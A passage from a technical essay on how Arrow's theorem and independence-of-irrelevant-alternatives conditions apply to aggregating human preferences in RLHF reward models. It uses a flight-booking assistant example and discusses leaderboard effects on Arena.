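For a developer, the procedure Arrow recommended matters more than what he meant. Deleting X from every ranking before aggregation guarantees INFA under any rule, because no opinion about X remains in the data. In the booking example, this leaves a simple vote of 60 to 40 for A. Deletion doesn't guarantee INOA, as the recount with Q removed shows.

### Two ways to use the Borda rule

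The Borda rule can satisfy either condition, depending on when the developer does the counting.

One method is to calculate the scores once, from the full rankings, and have the assistant take the highest-scoring option available. This is a ranking policy, meaning that the assistant uses the same fixed ranking for every menu. It satisfies INOA because removing an option doesn't change any other option's score, so if B has the highest score on a menu, it still does after A or X is removed.

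The same method violates INFA. In the booking example, B beats A by 80 points to 60. Suppose the forty people who rank B first come to dislike automatic booking (X) and move it from second place to last, below A. A gains a point from each of them and now beats B by 100 to 80. The assistant switches from drafting a message to giving instructions, even though the available options are still A and B and nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

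The other method is to delete the unavailable options and recalculate the scores for each menu. This satisfies INFA, but it can violate INOA. Suppose the sixty don't trust an assistant with their card details, so they rank A over B over X, while the forty rank B over X over A as before. When the booking tool works, the scores are 140 for B, 120 for A and 40 for X, and the assistant drafts a message. When the tool fails, A beats B by 60 to 40, and the assistant gives instructions instead, even though it wasn't going to use the tool.

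Karni objects that results like this make what counts as just depend on which outcomes happen to be feasible. There is also a practical risk that an operator who wanted users to get instructions could bring that about by disabling the booking tool, without changing any rankings.

The switch is less arbitrary than the diner's, though. When X was available, the rule could take the fact that the forty ranked X between B and A as a sign that they strongly preferred B to A. Once X becomes unavailable, INFA forbids the rule from using that information.

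### Why no ordinary rule satisfies both

Replacing the Borda rule with majority voting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 35 annotators rank A over B over X, 33 rank B over X over A, and 32 rank X over A over B. A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats X by 68 to 32, and X beats A by 65 to 35. Because these majorities form a cycle, any rule that follows the majority on every menu of two violates INOA. If it picks A from all three options, removing B makes it switch to X. If it picks B, removing X makes it switch to A, and if it picks X, removing A makes it switch to B.

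The general result covers every rule, including those that sometimes overrule a majority. It assumes that there are at least three options, that annotators may rank them in any order without ties, and that the rule picks one option from every menu. It also assumes that the rule respects unanimity, meaning it never picks an option if everyone prefers another on the menu.

INOA implies that, with the rankings fixed, the rule's choices follow a single ordering of the options. A ranks above B in this ordering if the rule picks A from the menu of those two. Suppose it does, and that it also picks B over X. From all three, the rule can't pick B, because INOA would then make it pick B over A. It can't pick X either, because it would then have to pick X over B. So it must pick A, and by INOA it also picks A over X. The pairwise choices therefore never form a cycle, so they order all the options.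 By INOA, the rule's choice from a larger menu must also beat each of the others in a pair, so it is the highest option on that menu. Busetto and Codognato (2009) give a short proof that INOA holds exactly when such an ordering exists, in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Strategy-Proof and Non-Dictatorial Social Choice Functions*. They credit Karni and Schmeidler with showing that the pairwise choices form an ordering.

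Under INFA, this ordering satisfies Arrow's pairwise condition, because the order of A and B is the rule's choice when only those two are available, and that choice depends only on preferences between A and B. The ordering also satisfies unanimity, because if everyone prefers A to B, the rule picks A from the pair, which places A above B.

The ordering now meets all the requirements of Arrow's theorem. With three or more options and no restriction on people's rankings, any social ordering that respects unanimity and satisfies the pairwise condition has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences it always follows. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) proves the version of this theorem for choices from menus, using the same link between consistent choices and a single ordering.

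The proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive groups, meaning groups whose members' shared preference between any two options always determines the collective ordering of those options. Suppose a group can put A above B when all its members prefer A and everyone else prefers B. Let the members rank A over B over X, and let everyone else put B first, with A and X in either order. The collective ordering puts A above B because of the group and B above X because everyone agrees, so it puts A above X. By the pairwise condition, the order of A and X depends only on how people rank those two. Since each outsider could have ranked them either way, the group can always put A above X. Similar steps extend its power to every pair, so the group is decisive.

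The next step shows that a decisive group of two or more people always contains a smaller decisive group. The proof splits the group into two parts. The first part ranks A over B over X, the second ranks B over X over A, and everyone outside the group ranks X over A over B. Everyone in the decisive group prefers B to X, so B is above X in the combined ranking. If A is also above X, only the first part wanted that, so the first part is decisive. Otherwise X is above A, which puts B above A. Only the second part wanted that, so the second part is decisive.

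Unanimity makes the full panel of one hundred annotators decisive. Repeatedly splitting the decisive group produces smaller decisive groups until one annotator remains. The ordering then follows that annotator's ranking even when the other 99 disagree.

### Ways around the limit

Some apparent ways around the conflict don't work. A developer might require consistency only when options are removed from the complete list, and not when an already shortened menu is shortened further. Man and Takayama prove that this weaker requirement, combined with INFA and a form of unanimity, still leaves a dictator. If the dictator is indifferent between the best options, the choice passes to a second person, then a third, in a fixed order. Ruling out two-option menus doesn't help either. Le Breton and Weymark describe a theorem by David Grether and Charles Plott showing that the conflict remains when every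 menu has at least some minimum number of options, as long as that minimum is smaller than the full list and all menus of at least that size can occur.

Restricting the possible rankings helps. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as answers ordered by length, and each annotator has a favourite length and likes answers less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of annotators, majority voting then always produces an ordering, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. Majority voting also satisfies INFA, INOA and unanimity without a dictator. But the booking example doesn't fit this pattern if its options are ordered by how much the assistant does, which is the most natural line. The message to the agent then lies between instructions and booking, and the sixty rank it below both.

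Another solution is more relevant to assistants, because they can almost always decline a request. Le Breton and Weymark report a result by Allan Gibbard, Aanund Hylland and Weymark for cases where one option is on every menu. For an assistant, that option can be a refusal. Each annotator gives a response +1 if they prefer it to a refusal and −1 if they prefer the refusal. The rule picks the available response with the highest total. Opinions about unavailable responses don't affect the totals of available ones, so INFA holds. A response's total is the same on every menu, so INOA holds too.

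This rule's weakness is that it produces many ties. If all one hundred annotators prefer both A and B to a refusal, A and B each score 100, even though sixty people prefer A. The rule first breaks ties in favour of the response with fewer negative votes, but here neither has any. It then follows the ranking of one named annotator, or of a second if the first is indifferent. One person would therefore decide this case, although nobody is a dictator over every decision. The rule works better when annotators mainly disagree over whether a response is worth giving at all. If thirty annotators prefer a refusal to B, the message to an agent, and everyone still prefers A, the instructions, to a refusal, A beats B by 100 to 40.

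A developer can also give up the requirement that the rule always picks the same option from the same data, and choose by lottery.

### The case for ignoring unavailable options

If a developer can't have both conditions, the reasons for INFA must justify giving up INOA or something else. The simplest reason is that X is irrelevant because the assistant can't do it. This is a good reason not to choose X but a weaker reason to ignore people's opinions of it, which may be evidence of how strongly they prefer A to B.

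Gerry Mackie, a political theorist, argues that defenders of Arrow's condition use "irrelevant" in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the 2000 US presidential election. Whether voters preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush shouldn't depend on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. But the pairwise condition also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and relevant in the ordinary sense.

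Mackie's objection doesn't apply to INFA alone. If A, B and a refusal are all available, INFA lets the developer use opinions about the refusal when choosing between A and B. But INFA and INOA together imply the pairwise condition, which excludes those opinions, and Mackie objects to that exclusion. Maskin's *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* proposes a weaker condition than Arrow's for a related reason, which is that Arrow's prevents the strength of people's preferences from being taken into account.

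INFA also reduces the number of questions a developer has to ask. With ten responses, of which six are available, comparing every pair takes 45 questions per annotator, while comparing only the available pairs takes 15. This reduction depends on knowing the menu in advance. If any of the ten might be unavailable on a given day, the developer needs all 45 comparisons and may also have to recalculate the result for each of the 1,013 possible menus of two or more options. INOA has an advantage here because a ranking policy needs only one stored list.

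Resistance to misreporting is a better argument. Karni calls a rule cheat-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Any cheat-proof rule must satisfy INFA, at least when rankings have no ties. Suppose an annotator could change the outcome from A to B by moving only X in her ranking. Her preference between A and B is the same in both rankings, so she would submit whichever one got her the outcome she prefers, even if it was false. But a rule can satisfy INFA without being cheat-proof, as Karni shows with a rule of Gibbard's. Angelina would like to marry Edwin, who would rather stay single, and a judge would also marry her. By pretending that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Angelina gets Edwin. INFA doesn't prevent this because all three outcomes were available.

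Le Breton and Weymark summarise a related argument by Plott. He argued that when people pursue their own interests within a procedure, the outcome can depend only on their preferences among the feasible options, so nearly any workable procedure satisfies INFA. This treats INFA as a limit on what is achievable, not as an ideal. The argument is weak when a developer collects rankings and sets the assistant's behaviour directly, because the developer can decide to count opinions about X.

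Arrow later argued that society can observe what people choose from the options they have, but not how they would choose among options it can't offer. This argument is weak for human feedback, because annotators routinely compare responses written by people or by other models, and they can rank a response that books a flight whether or not the assistant has a booking tool. Even in elections, the argument doesn't support the full pairwise condition, since preferences about Nader were as observable as any others. Hansson also objected that Arrow's condition covers every possible menu, while the argument concerns only the one society faces.

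Annotators' opinions about X may be less reliable than their choices between responses they can read and use in full. An annotator who ranks X above A is reacting to a description of a booking, and has neither received a ticket nor paid for one. She may also have assumed that the assistant could make the booking. Her ranking is still evidence of what she wants. Doubts about its reliability could justify giving it less weight, but INFA requires giving it none.

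### What Arrow's theorem implies for AI systems

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that RLHF has limits. He treats the people who give feedback as voters and the model's outputs as the options. He notes that any rule satisfying unanimity, transitivity and Arrow's independence condition must give one person all the power. He therefore concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through RLHF while treating all voters equally. He recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users instead of trying to align one system with everybody.

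Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule meets all of his conditions for every possible set of rankings. Developers can still treat annotators equally. The Borda rule does so, since swapping two annotators' rankings never changes the result. It also respects unanimity and produces an ordering, but it violates independence. Usher (2017), in *Interpreting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the theorem is really about spoilers, candidates who can't win but can change which of the others does. X in the booking example fits that description well.

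Mishra's illustration supports this reading. Thirty percent of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 has the most first choices. But if output 3 is eliminated for having the fewest first choices, and its supporters' votes pass to their second choice, output 1 wins with 55%. (Mishra swaps these two results.) The majorities form a cycle, so there is no obviously correct answer. Both methods count every person equally, so requiring equal treatment narrows the choice of rule but doesn't settle it.

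His recommendation that developers disclose their rules is still sensible even without an impossibility theorem, because reasonable rules can give different results. His broader claim, that any system trained with RLHF will violate some of each user's private preferences, relies on the economist Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights, not Arrow's.

Arrow's theorem does have a narrower consequence for reward models that give each response a single score, since those scores put the responses in order. If annotators may rank the responses in any way, and the training method treats annotators equally and respects unanimity, the resulting order must violate the pairwise condition for some set of rankings. Better data or a larger model won't remove that possibility, so the developer can only choose where to accept violations.

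### Matching the condition to the system

If the assistant will never have a booking tool, and its menu is always A and B, I would enforce INFA unless there is good reason to think that opinions about X reveal how strongly people feel. Giving up INOA then does no harm, because the assistant never faces a second menu on which its choices could be inconsistent. The developer can delete X from the rankings and aggregate what remains.

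Choosing a condition is harder when the menu changes from one request to the next. A single reward model satisfies INOA as long as the assistant takes the highest-scoring available response, since each response keeps its score whatever else is available. That makes the assistant predictable and prevents operators from changing its choice by removing options it wouldn't have used. However, people's opinions about an unavailable response can still determine which of two available responses scores higher. Recalculating the scores for each menu avoids this, but the assistant may then change its answer when an option it hadn't chosen is removed.

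The table below compares six rules, assuming at least three options and a fixed order for breaking ties between Borda scores. The last column shows whether a rule gives an answer for every set of rankings and every menu. Each rule fails in exactly one column.

| Rule | INFA | INOA | Respects unanimity | No dictator | Always gives an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda over all options, then take the highest available | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
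| Borda recalculated on each menu | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A ranking the developer fixes without consulting annotators | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One annotator's ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The option that beats every other by a majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, majorities can cycle or tie |
| Votes for or against each response compared with a refusal, with the tie-breaks described above | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the refusal must be on every menu |

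## How unavailable options change a trained reward model

A reward model's fixed scores satisfy INOA but can violate INFA, because annotators' opinions about X can change the scores of A and B. The size of the change depends on the training loss and on how often annotators compare X with the other responses. The change is easiest to calculate for a reward model that can score each response independently. Real reward models can do this only roughly, because they share parameters across responses.

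### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Suppose annotators compare responses i and j a total of n_ij times, and i wins w_ij of those comparisons. Writing σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \ln \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Training adjusts the rewards until no small change to any of them lowers the loss. At that point the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

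$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\, \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response i, and the right side is the number of wins response i actually had. These totals must match for every response, but the predicted and actual wins for individual pairs can differ. The model can predict too few wins for A over B as long as it predicts too many for A over X by the same amount.

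Now suppose annotators compare every pair the same number of times. Dividing by that number turns the left side into a sum of σ(r_i − r_j) over i's opponents. Adding one half, for an imaginary comparison of i with itself, extends the sum to all the responses. The sum is then the same increasing function of r_i for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. The Borda score counts wins against equally sampled opponents, so the rewards rank the responses by Borda score.

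Halpern and colleagues restate this result in their 2026 survey and trace the matching of wins to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry. They credit Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) with stating the link to Borda for RLHF. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) cites the same work for this link.

In Halpern and colleagues' version, the developer draws both responses in each pair from the same pool. A response's Borda score is then the chance that it is preferred to a random response from that pool, so changing the pool can change the ranking even if people's preferences stay the same.

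### Fitting the booking example

When each pair is compared 100 times, X wins 160 of its 200 comparisons, B wins 80 and A wins 60. With B's reward set at 0, the best-fitting rewards are 1.24 for X and −0.31 for A.

| Comparison | Annotators | Model fitted with X | Model fitted without X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| X preferred to B | 60% | 78% | – |
| X preferred to A | 100% | 82% | – |

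The model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, but 60% do. Without the comparisons involving X, it would predict exactly 60% and give A a reward 0.41 higher than B's.

The error arises because no three scores can reproduce all three results. X and A each beat B 60% of the time, so under the Bradley–Terry model X and A should be equally good, but every annotator prefers X to A. Fitting the model raises X's score and lowers A's until each option's predicted total wins match the data, but the predicted win rate for every pair is wrong. Adding more annotators split in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the fitted rewards would be the same.

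### How many comparisons with X it takes

The order of A and B depends on the share of comparisons that involve X. Suppose half of them do, split equally between A and B. Out of 100 comparisons, 50 are between A and B, 25 are between A and X, and 25 are between B and X. A wins 30 of its comparisons with B and none with X. B wins 20 against A and 10 against X, so both finish with 30 wins. Since A and B are compared with X equally often, equal wins mean equal rewards. If more than half of all comparisons involve X, B gets the higher reward.

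| Share of comparisons involving X | A's reward minus B's | Predicted share preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 60% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 56% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 67% (all pairs equally often) | −0.31 | 42% |
| 80% | −0.76 | 32% |

If a developer draws both responses independently from one pool in which A and B are equally common, X reaches the threshold when it makes up a fifth of the pool. A dataset that includes responses from several stronger models could easily contain that much. Below the threshold, the reward model still ranks A above B, but X narrows A's lead.

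X's effect also depends on which responses annotators compare it with. If they compare X only with B, the gap between A and B stays at 0.41 however many of these comparisons the developer collects, because the model can fit them by adjusting X's reward alone. X affects the gap only if comparisons link it to both A and B, directly or through other responses.

X's popularity alone does no damage either. If all one hundred annotators ranked X first, training would push X's reward up without limit, and the gap between A and B would settle at 0.41. B gains in the booking example because forty people prefer it to X, while nobody prefers A to X. Those forty judgements may reflect how much the forty people care, in which case the reversed order could even be the better one. But the loss counts the judgements as wins for B whatever the reason.

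### From the reward model to the assistant

The final training stage can turn this small error into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually set a multiplier on the penalty for departing from the starting model. A multiplier of 0.1 corresponds to β = 10 in the idealised formula for the trained system, so a gap of 0.305 in B's favour multiplies the odds of B over A by e^3.05, or about 21. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained assistant drafts a message to an agent (B) 95% of the time. If the reward model were fitted without X, the assistant would instead give instructions (A) 98% of the time.

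A heavier penalty limits the damage. At β = 1, the same gap leads the assistant to choose B 58% of the time.

The assistant never books a flight in these cases, so a developer who checks only for attempted or falsely claimed bookings would find nothing wrong.

### When comparisons with X do no harm

If the Bradley–Terry model holds for the population, comparisons with X don't distort the reward gap between A and B. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that training then recovers the rewards behind people's choices. Those rewards match every pair at once, so fitting the comparisons with X doesn't worsen the fit for A and B, however often X appears.

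For this to hold, the odds have to multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 2 and X to A by 2 to 1, they must prefer X to B by 3 to 1. When the odds do multiply this way, comparisons with X add useful indirect evidence about A and B. With one hundred comparisons between A and B alone, the standard error of their reward gap is about 0.20. Adding a hundred comparisons of X with A and a hundred of X with B reduces it to about 0.17, the same reduction as about 42 more direct comparisons of A with B would give.

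A developer can check the multiplication rule on any three responses that annotators have compared often enough. The booking data fail this check. The odds of A over B and of X over B are both 1.5, so the odds of X over A should be 1, but X wins every time. Many datasets can't be checked this way because they have only one judgement of each pair.

### One annotator for each comparison

Xiao and colleagues study that kind of dataset. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair, since a second judgement would roughly double the cost. Each pair then has an outright winner, and a response's Borda score is the number of opponents it beats. Under this assumption, they prove that the reward model follows the annotators' judgements whenever those judgements form a consistent ranking, and that a response that beats every other gets the highest reward. Neither guarantee holds on general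 data, and they offer their result as an explanation of why RLHF works well anyway.

The guarantee concerns the recorded verdicts, so it offers little protection in the booking example. Suppose the developer picks a different annotator at random for each pair. X always beats A, but the other two results depend on who judges them:

| Verdicts on the other two pairs | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
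| A beats B, X beats B | 36% | A above B |
| A beats B, B beats X | 24% | Three-way tie |
| B beats A | 40% | B above A |

B is therefore more likely to be ranked above A than below it, although most people prefer A. If the annotators had compared only A and B, A would have ranked higher 60% of the time. The second row is a cycle in which each response wins once, so all three get the same reward.

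Having one annotator judge all three pairs avoids this problem. The reward model then copies that person's ranking, which puts A above B 60% of the time whether or not X is included. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI researchers who collected data in roughly this way, asking each annotator to rank four to nine responses to a prompt.

But a reward model learns from many prompts. Suppose the dataset contains thousands of nearly identical booking requests, each judged by one person, and the reward model scores them all alike. Together, those judgements produce the 60% and 100% shares in the first table, and B leads again. The assumption also doesn't fit every dataset. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, has several judgements of each pair.

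When each pair of responses has several judgements, Xiao and colleagues recommend training only on the majority's verdict, which keeps A above B in the booking example. They prove that the rewards then rank responses by how many majorities each one wins, a voting method called the Copeland rule. X can still affect how A ranks against B. In the earlier example with groups of 35, 33 and 32, the majorities form a cycle and each response wins one, so A and B tie even though 67 of the 100 prefer A to B.

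### Choosing a favourite from a longer list

The statistical version of "independence of irrelevant alternatives" concerns how people choose. For any two sets of options S and S′ that contain both A and B, it requires that

$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{P(A \mid S')}{P(B \mid S')}$$

This condition is a claim about annotators that can be false, whereas INFA and INOA are rules that a developer may choose to follow. The Bradley–Terry model and its extension to longer lists both assume this condition.

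Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is false for text, because different messages often mean the same thing. In their example, a chatbot guesses a person's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people choose each half the time. If "feline" is added, a model that assumes IIA predicts that people will choose each word one third of the time. But half would still choose "dog", and the cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline".

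The booking example violates the condition even though it contains no synonyms. If annotators pick one favourite from X, A and B, sixty pick X, forty pick B and nobody picks A. A reward model trained on these choices pushes A's reward down without limit and predicts that everyone prefers B to A. Without X, the sixty who picked it choose A. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, and the ratio of A to B choices changes only because X draws its support from people who would otherwise choose A. Asking for a single favourite is therefore much riskier than asking for pairwise comparisons when some options are unavailable.

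Xu and colleagues show how the same assumption can reward a system for writing what fewer people want. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of message, 40% prefer another, and everyone is indifferent between messages of the same kind. If people choose from a list with two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, each popular message gets 30% of the choices and the third message gets 40%. The reward model then scores the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29. With one message of each kind, it would have scored the popular kind higher by 0.41.

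They then prove a general version for lists drawn from the starting model. For lists of three, their condition simplifies to

$$p < \frac{1 + \zeta}{3}$$

where p is the share of people who prefer the popular kind and ζ is the chance that the starting model writes it. When the condition holds, the trained system ends up writing the less popular kind almost always, given enough data. If the starting model writes the popular kind 90% of the time, that kind needs the support of more than 63% of people to win. A starting model that already does what most people want makes the problem worse, since more popular messages then compete with one another. For pairs, the same formula gives a threshold of one half, so the majority gets its way.

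To test this on a trained model, Xu and colleagues used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" and answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another copy of GPT-4 simulated the annotators and chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers learned this preference and predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs. When the training data instead consisted of lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50% and the reward model favoured GPT-3.5. This happened because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The experiment used only one question and simulated annotators, but the same arithmetic applies more generally.

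Some training methods can go wrong even with pairwise data. Xu and colleagues also examine inclusive learning, which uses the logarithm of the system's own probability for a message as the reward. The method is meant to make the system write each kind of message as often as people prefer it. With ten possible messages of each kind, the system writes the popular kind 60% of the time, as intended. With ten of the popular kind and one hundred of the other, this falls to 13%. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because a long answer can be worded in many more ways than a short one.

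Xu and colleagues say that the flaw isn't pronounced in the usual method of fitting a reward model to pairs. That is true of their examples, where people are indifferent between messages of the same kind, but not of the booking example, where pairwise data also put A and B in the wrong order.

### A refitting test

A developer can measure the effect of unavailable options by training the reward model twice, once on all the comparisons and once without those that include an unavailable response. The developer then counts the pairs of available responses that the two versions rank in different orders. In the booking example, the only pair of available responses is A and B, and the two versions rank them in opposite orders.

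Kendall's τ is a common way to report the count of reversed pairs. It is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. If 5% of pairs reverse, τ is 0.9. The developer should also report changes in the gaps, since a lead that shrinks from 0.41 to 0.05 leaves τ unchanged but makes a large difference to the trained assistant.

Some reversals will be noise, because two responses with nearly equal rewards can swap places after any change to the data, or when the developer retrains a neural reward model with another random seed. The developer can see which reversals persist by repeating both fits on resampled data with several seeds. If annotators compared the two responses directly, the developer can also check which order the majority supports.

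The second fit may have too little data to rank some responses. If annotators compared A and B only with X, deleting those comparisons leaves no evidence about which is better. More generally, comparisons must still connect all the available responses, directly or through other available responses. A finite best fit also requires that, for any division of these responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A pair that can't be ordered from the second fit shouldn't count as reversed or unchanged.

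### Retired models on public leaderboards

This problem occurs in practice on chatbot leaderboards. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, fits a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes between anonymous chatbots, so it scores chatbots instead of responses. A retired chatbot is like X because users can no longer choose it, but its past results still affect the other chatbots' scores.

Arena often retires models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts 47 models that Arena had officially retired and another 205 that it had stopped showing to voters without an announcement. According to its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena may retire a model that is no longer public, has a newer version, or is worse than cheaper rivals, and it lists the retired models publicly.

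Arena deliberately keeps old votes from contests with unlisted models. An August 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that these votes are informative about the listed models and make their scores less variable. This is correct if the Bradley–Terry model holds, for the same reason that comparisons with X can make the estimate of the gap between A and B more precise. Otherwise, the extra votes can make a wrong ranking look more certain.

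*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates one way this can go wrong. Four models compete in 2,000 contests, which begin mostly with one type of task and shift towards another. If one model retires halfway, the other three rank differently than if all four had competed throughout. One of those three has a 90% chance of beating the retired model on the first type of task but only a 20% chance on the second, so it keeps credit for its early wins and avoids the later losses when that model retires.

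This differs somewhat from the booking problem because the retired model's results are out of date, whereas the annotators judged X at the same time as A and B. A second simulation varies which of seven models are compared with each other. The fitted ranking matches the true one when there are many different pairings, but restricting the pairings puts four of the seven models in the wrong position.

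Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) come closer to the refitting test, with real votes, in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They took 57,477 human votes on 64 models from Arena, removed one model and all its contests (6.2% of the data), and fitted the scores again. In the ranking of the 63 remaining models, 28 changed position, one of them by ten places. Kendall's τ fell by 0.03, which corresponds to roughly 29 reversed pairs out of 1,953.

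To avoid refitting 64 times, they estimated the effect of removing each model from the slope and curvature of the loss, then refitted only without the model whose removal they expected to matter most. A typical retirement would therefore probably have a smaller effect, but they removed just one model, while Arena has retired many.

The share of contests removed poorly predicted how much the rankings changed. In MT-Bench, a smaller set of expert judgements, removing a model that took part in 30.3% of contests changed no ranks. In a set of historical basketball results, removing one team that played in 0.5% of the games changed the ranks of 27 others, one of them by 13 places. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that the best predictor they examined was how well connected the removed competitor was to the others.

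Some of the movement on Arena may be noise, because many of the models are nearly tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues could change which models made the top 22 by deleting two well-chosen votes. They had to delete 19 to change the top 22 so clearly that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. They didn't compare removing a whole model with removing 6.2% of votes at random, so it is unclear how many of the 28 changes reflect a real conflict between the votes and the Bradley–Terry model.

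Arena also gives less weight to frequent pairings, which it says keeps its scores unbiased however it chooses which models to compare. In the booking example, weighting every pair equally would make the result independent of how often X appears, but the prediction for A over B would always be 42%.

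## Deciding which comparisons to keep, drop or reweight

If a reward model scored each response independently, dropping every comparison with X would restore A's 60 to 40 lead with little downside. But real reward models turn each response into a list of numbers, its features, and compute every reward from those features with the same parameters. A judgement about X therefore also changes the scores of A and B.

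Comparisons between responses the assistant can't carry out can still be useful. Suppose annotators compare two responses that both book a flight, and they prefer the one that confirms the date first. The assistant can't book flights, but the reward model can learn from the comparison that confirming the date is good, and the assistant can do that before it drafts a message to an agent. Dropping the comparison would lose this information.

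### How X changes the scores of A and B

The harm is easiest to see in a reward model whose only feature is how much of the task the assistant takes on. The feature is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for X, and the reward is θ times the feature, where θ is the only trainable parameter. The table shows the best fit when annotators compare each listed pair 100 times.

| Pairs compared | B's reward minus A's | Predicted share preferring A to B |
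|---|---|---|
| A with B | −0.41 | 60% |
| A with B, X with B | 0 | 50% |
| A with B, X with B, X with A | 0.76 | 32% |

Comparing X only with B left the gap between A and B unchanged when the scores were independent, but here it eliminates A's lead because the feature that distinguishes X from B also distinguishes B from A. With all three pairs, B leads by 0.76, compared with 0.31 when the scores were independent.

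Training can also push a feature far beyond its level in the examples. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with a small Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. After they trained it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, it averaged 81.1. The model had learned to write more headings instead of matching the number in the preferred response. Annotators who prefer a booking to instructions may likewise teach an assistant to take on more of any task, which favours B.

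### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Much of the theory of shared parameters builds on a model from Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Each response i has a list of features, x_i, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, ⟨θ, x_i⟩. Each annotator has private weights and ranks the responses by them. Training looks for one set of weights θ that minimises

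$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\, \ell\big(\langle \theta, x_j - x_i \rangle\big)$$

where w_ij is the number of annotators who prefer i to j. Setting ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t) gives the Bradley–Terry loss.

Ge and colleagues test two requirements, Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Pareto optimality is another name for unanimity. Pairwise majority consistency requires training to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it. They prove that the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of similar losses can fail both requirements.

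Their proof starts with three responses scored on two features, P at (2, 1), Q at (1, 1) and R at (0, 0). Suppose two-thirds of annotators rank P over Q over R and the rest rank them in reverse. The best-fitting weights are about (0.47, 0), so training rewards the first feature and ignores the second. They then add a slightly altered copy of each response. The copy of R has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Every annotator prefers this copy to R, the larger group because it cares strongly about the second feature and the smaller group because it dislikes the first. The trained reward model still ranks R above the copy.

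Training leaves this error in place because R and its copy have nearly the same features. Their rewards therefore differ very little, whichever is higher, so the error adds almost nothing to the loss. Correcting it would mean changing the weights, which would worsen the fit for all the comparisons among P, Q and R.

This result also complicates Xiao and colleagues' proposed remedy of training only on the majority's verdict for each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that in the linear model, any rule that uses only majority verdicts must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They offer a rule that avoids both failures. It fills the ranking from the top by how many majorities each response wins, passing over a response for a position if no set of weights could put it there while preserving every unanimous preference.

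### One annotator is enough

The example above needs annotators who disagree, but Hollender and Kraiczy found one that needs only a single annotator and three responses, provided the length of the weight vector is fixed. The table gives a numerical version, with the responses renamed to match the booking example. The annotator values the first feature at 0.5 and the second at 1.

| Response | Features | Value to the annotator | Reward after training |
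|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The annotator ranks X over A over B, like the sixty in the booking example, but the trained reward model ranks B above A. Her true weights, scaled to length 1, give a loss of 1.68 over the three comparisons. The trained weights, about (1.00, 0.06), give a loss of 1.34. They rank A and B in the wrong order but separate X from both by a wide margin.

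If the developer drops X, only the comparison between A and B remains, and training orders them correctly. With independent scores, X did no harm when everyone ranked it first. Here, keeping X reverses the order of A and B even though the only annotator ranks X first.

Because the weight vector has a fixed length, more weight on one feature leaves less for the other. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement among annotators has a similar effect even without a fixed length. If some people prefer P to Q and others prefer Q to P, a large reward gap in either direction produces a high loss, so minimizing the loss keeps the weights small. Comparisons have more influence on how training divides weight between the features when they are common or when the two responses have very different features. Comparisons involving an unavailable response can meet both conditions, for instance if a much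 stronger model wrote the response and the dataset contains many like it.

### Larger reward models and more even data

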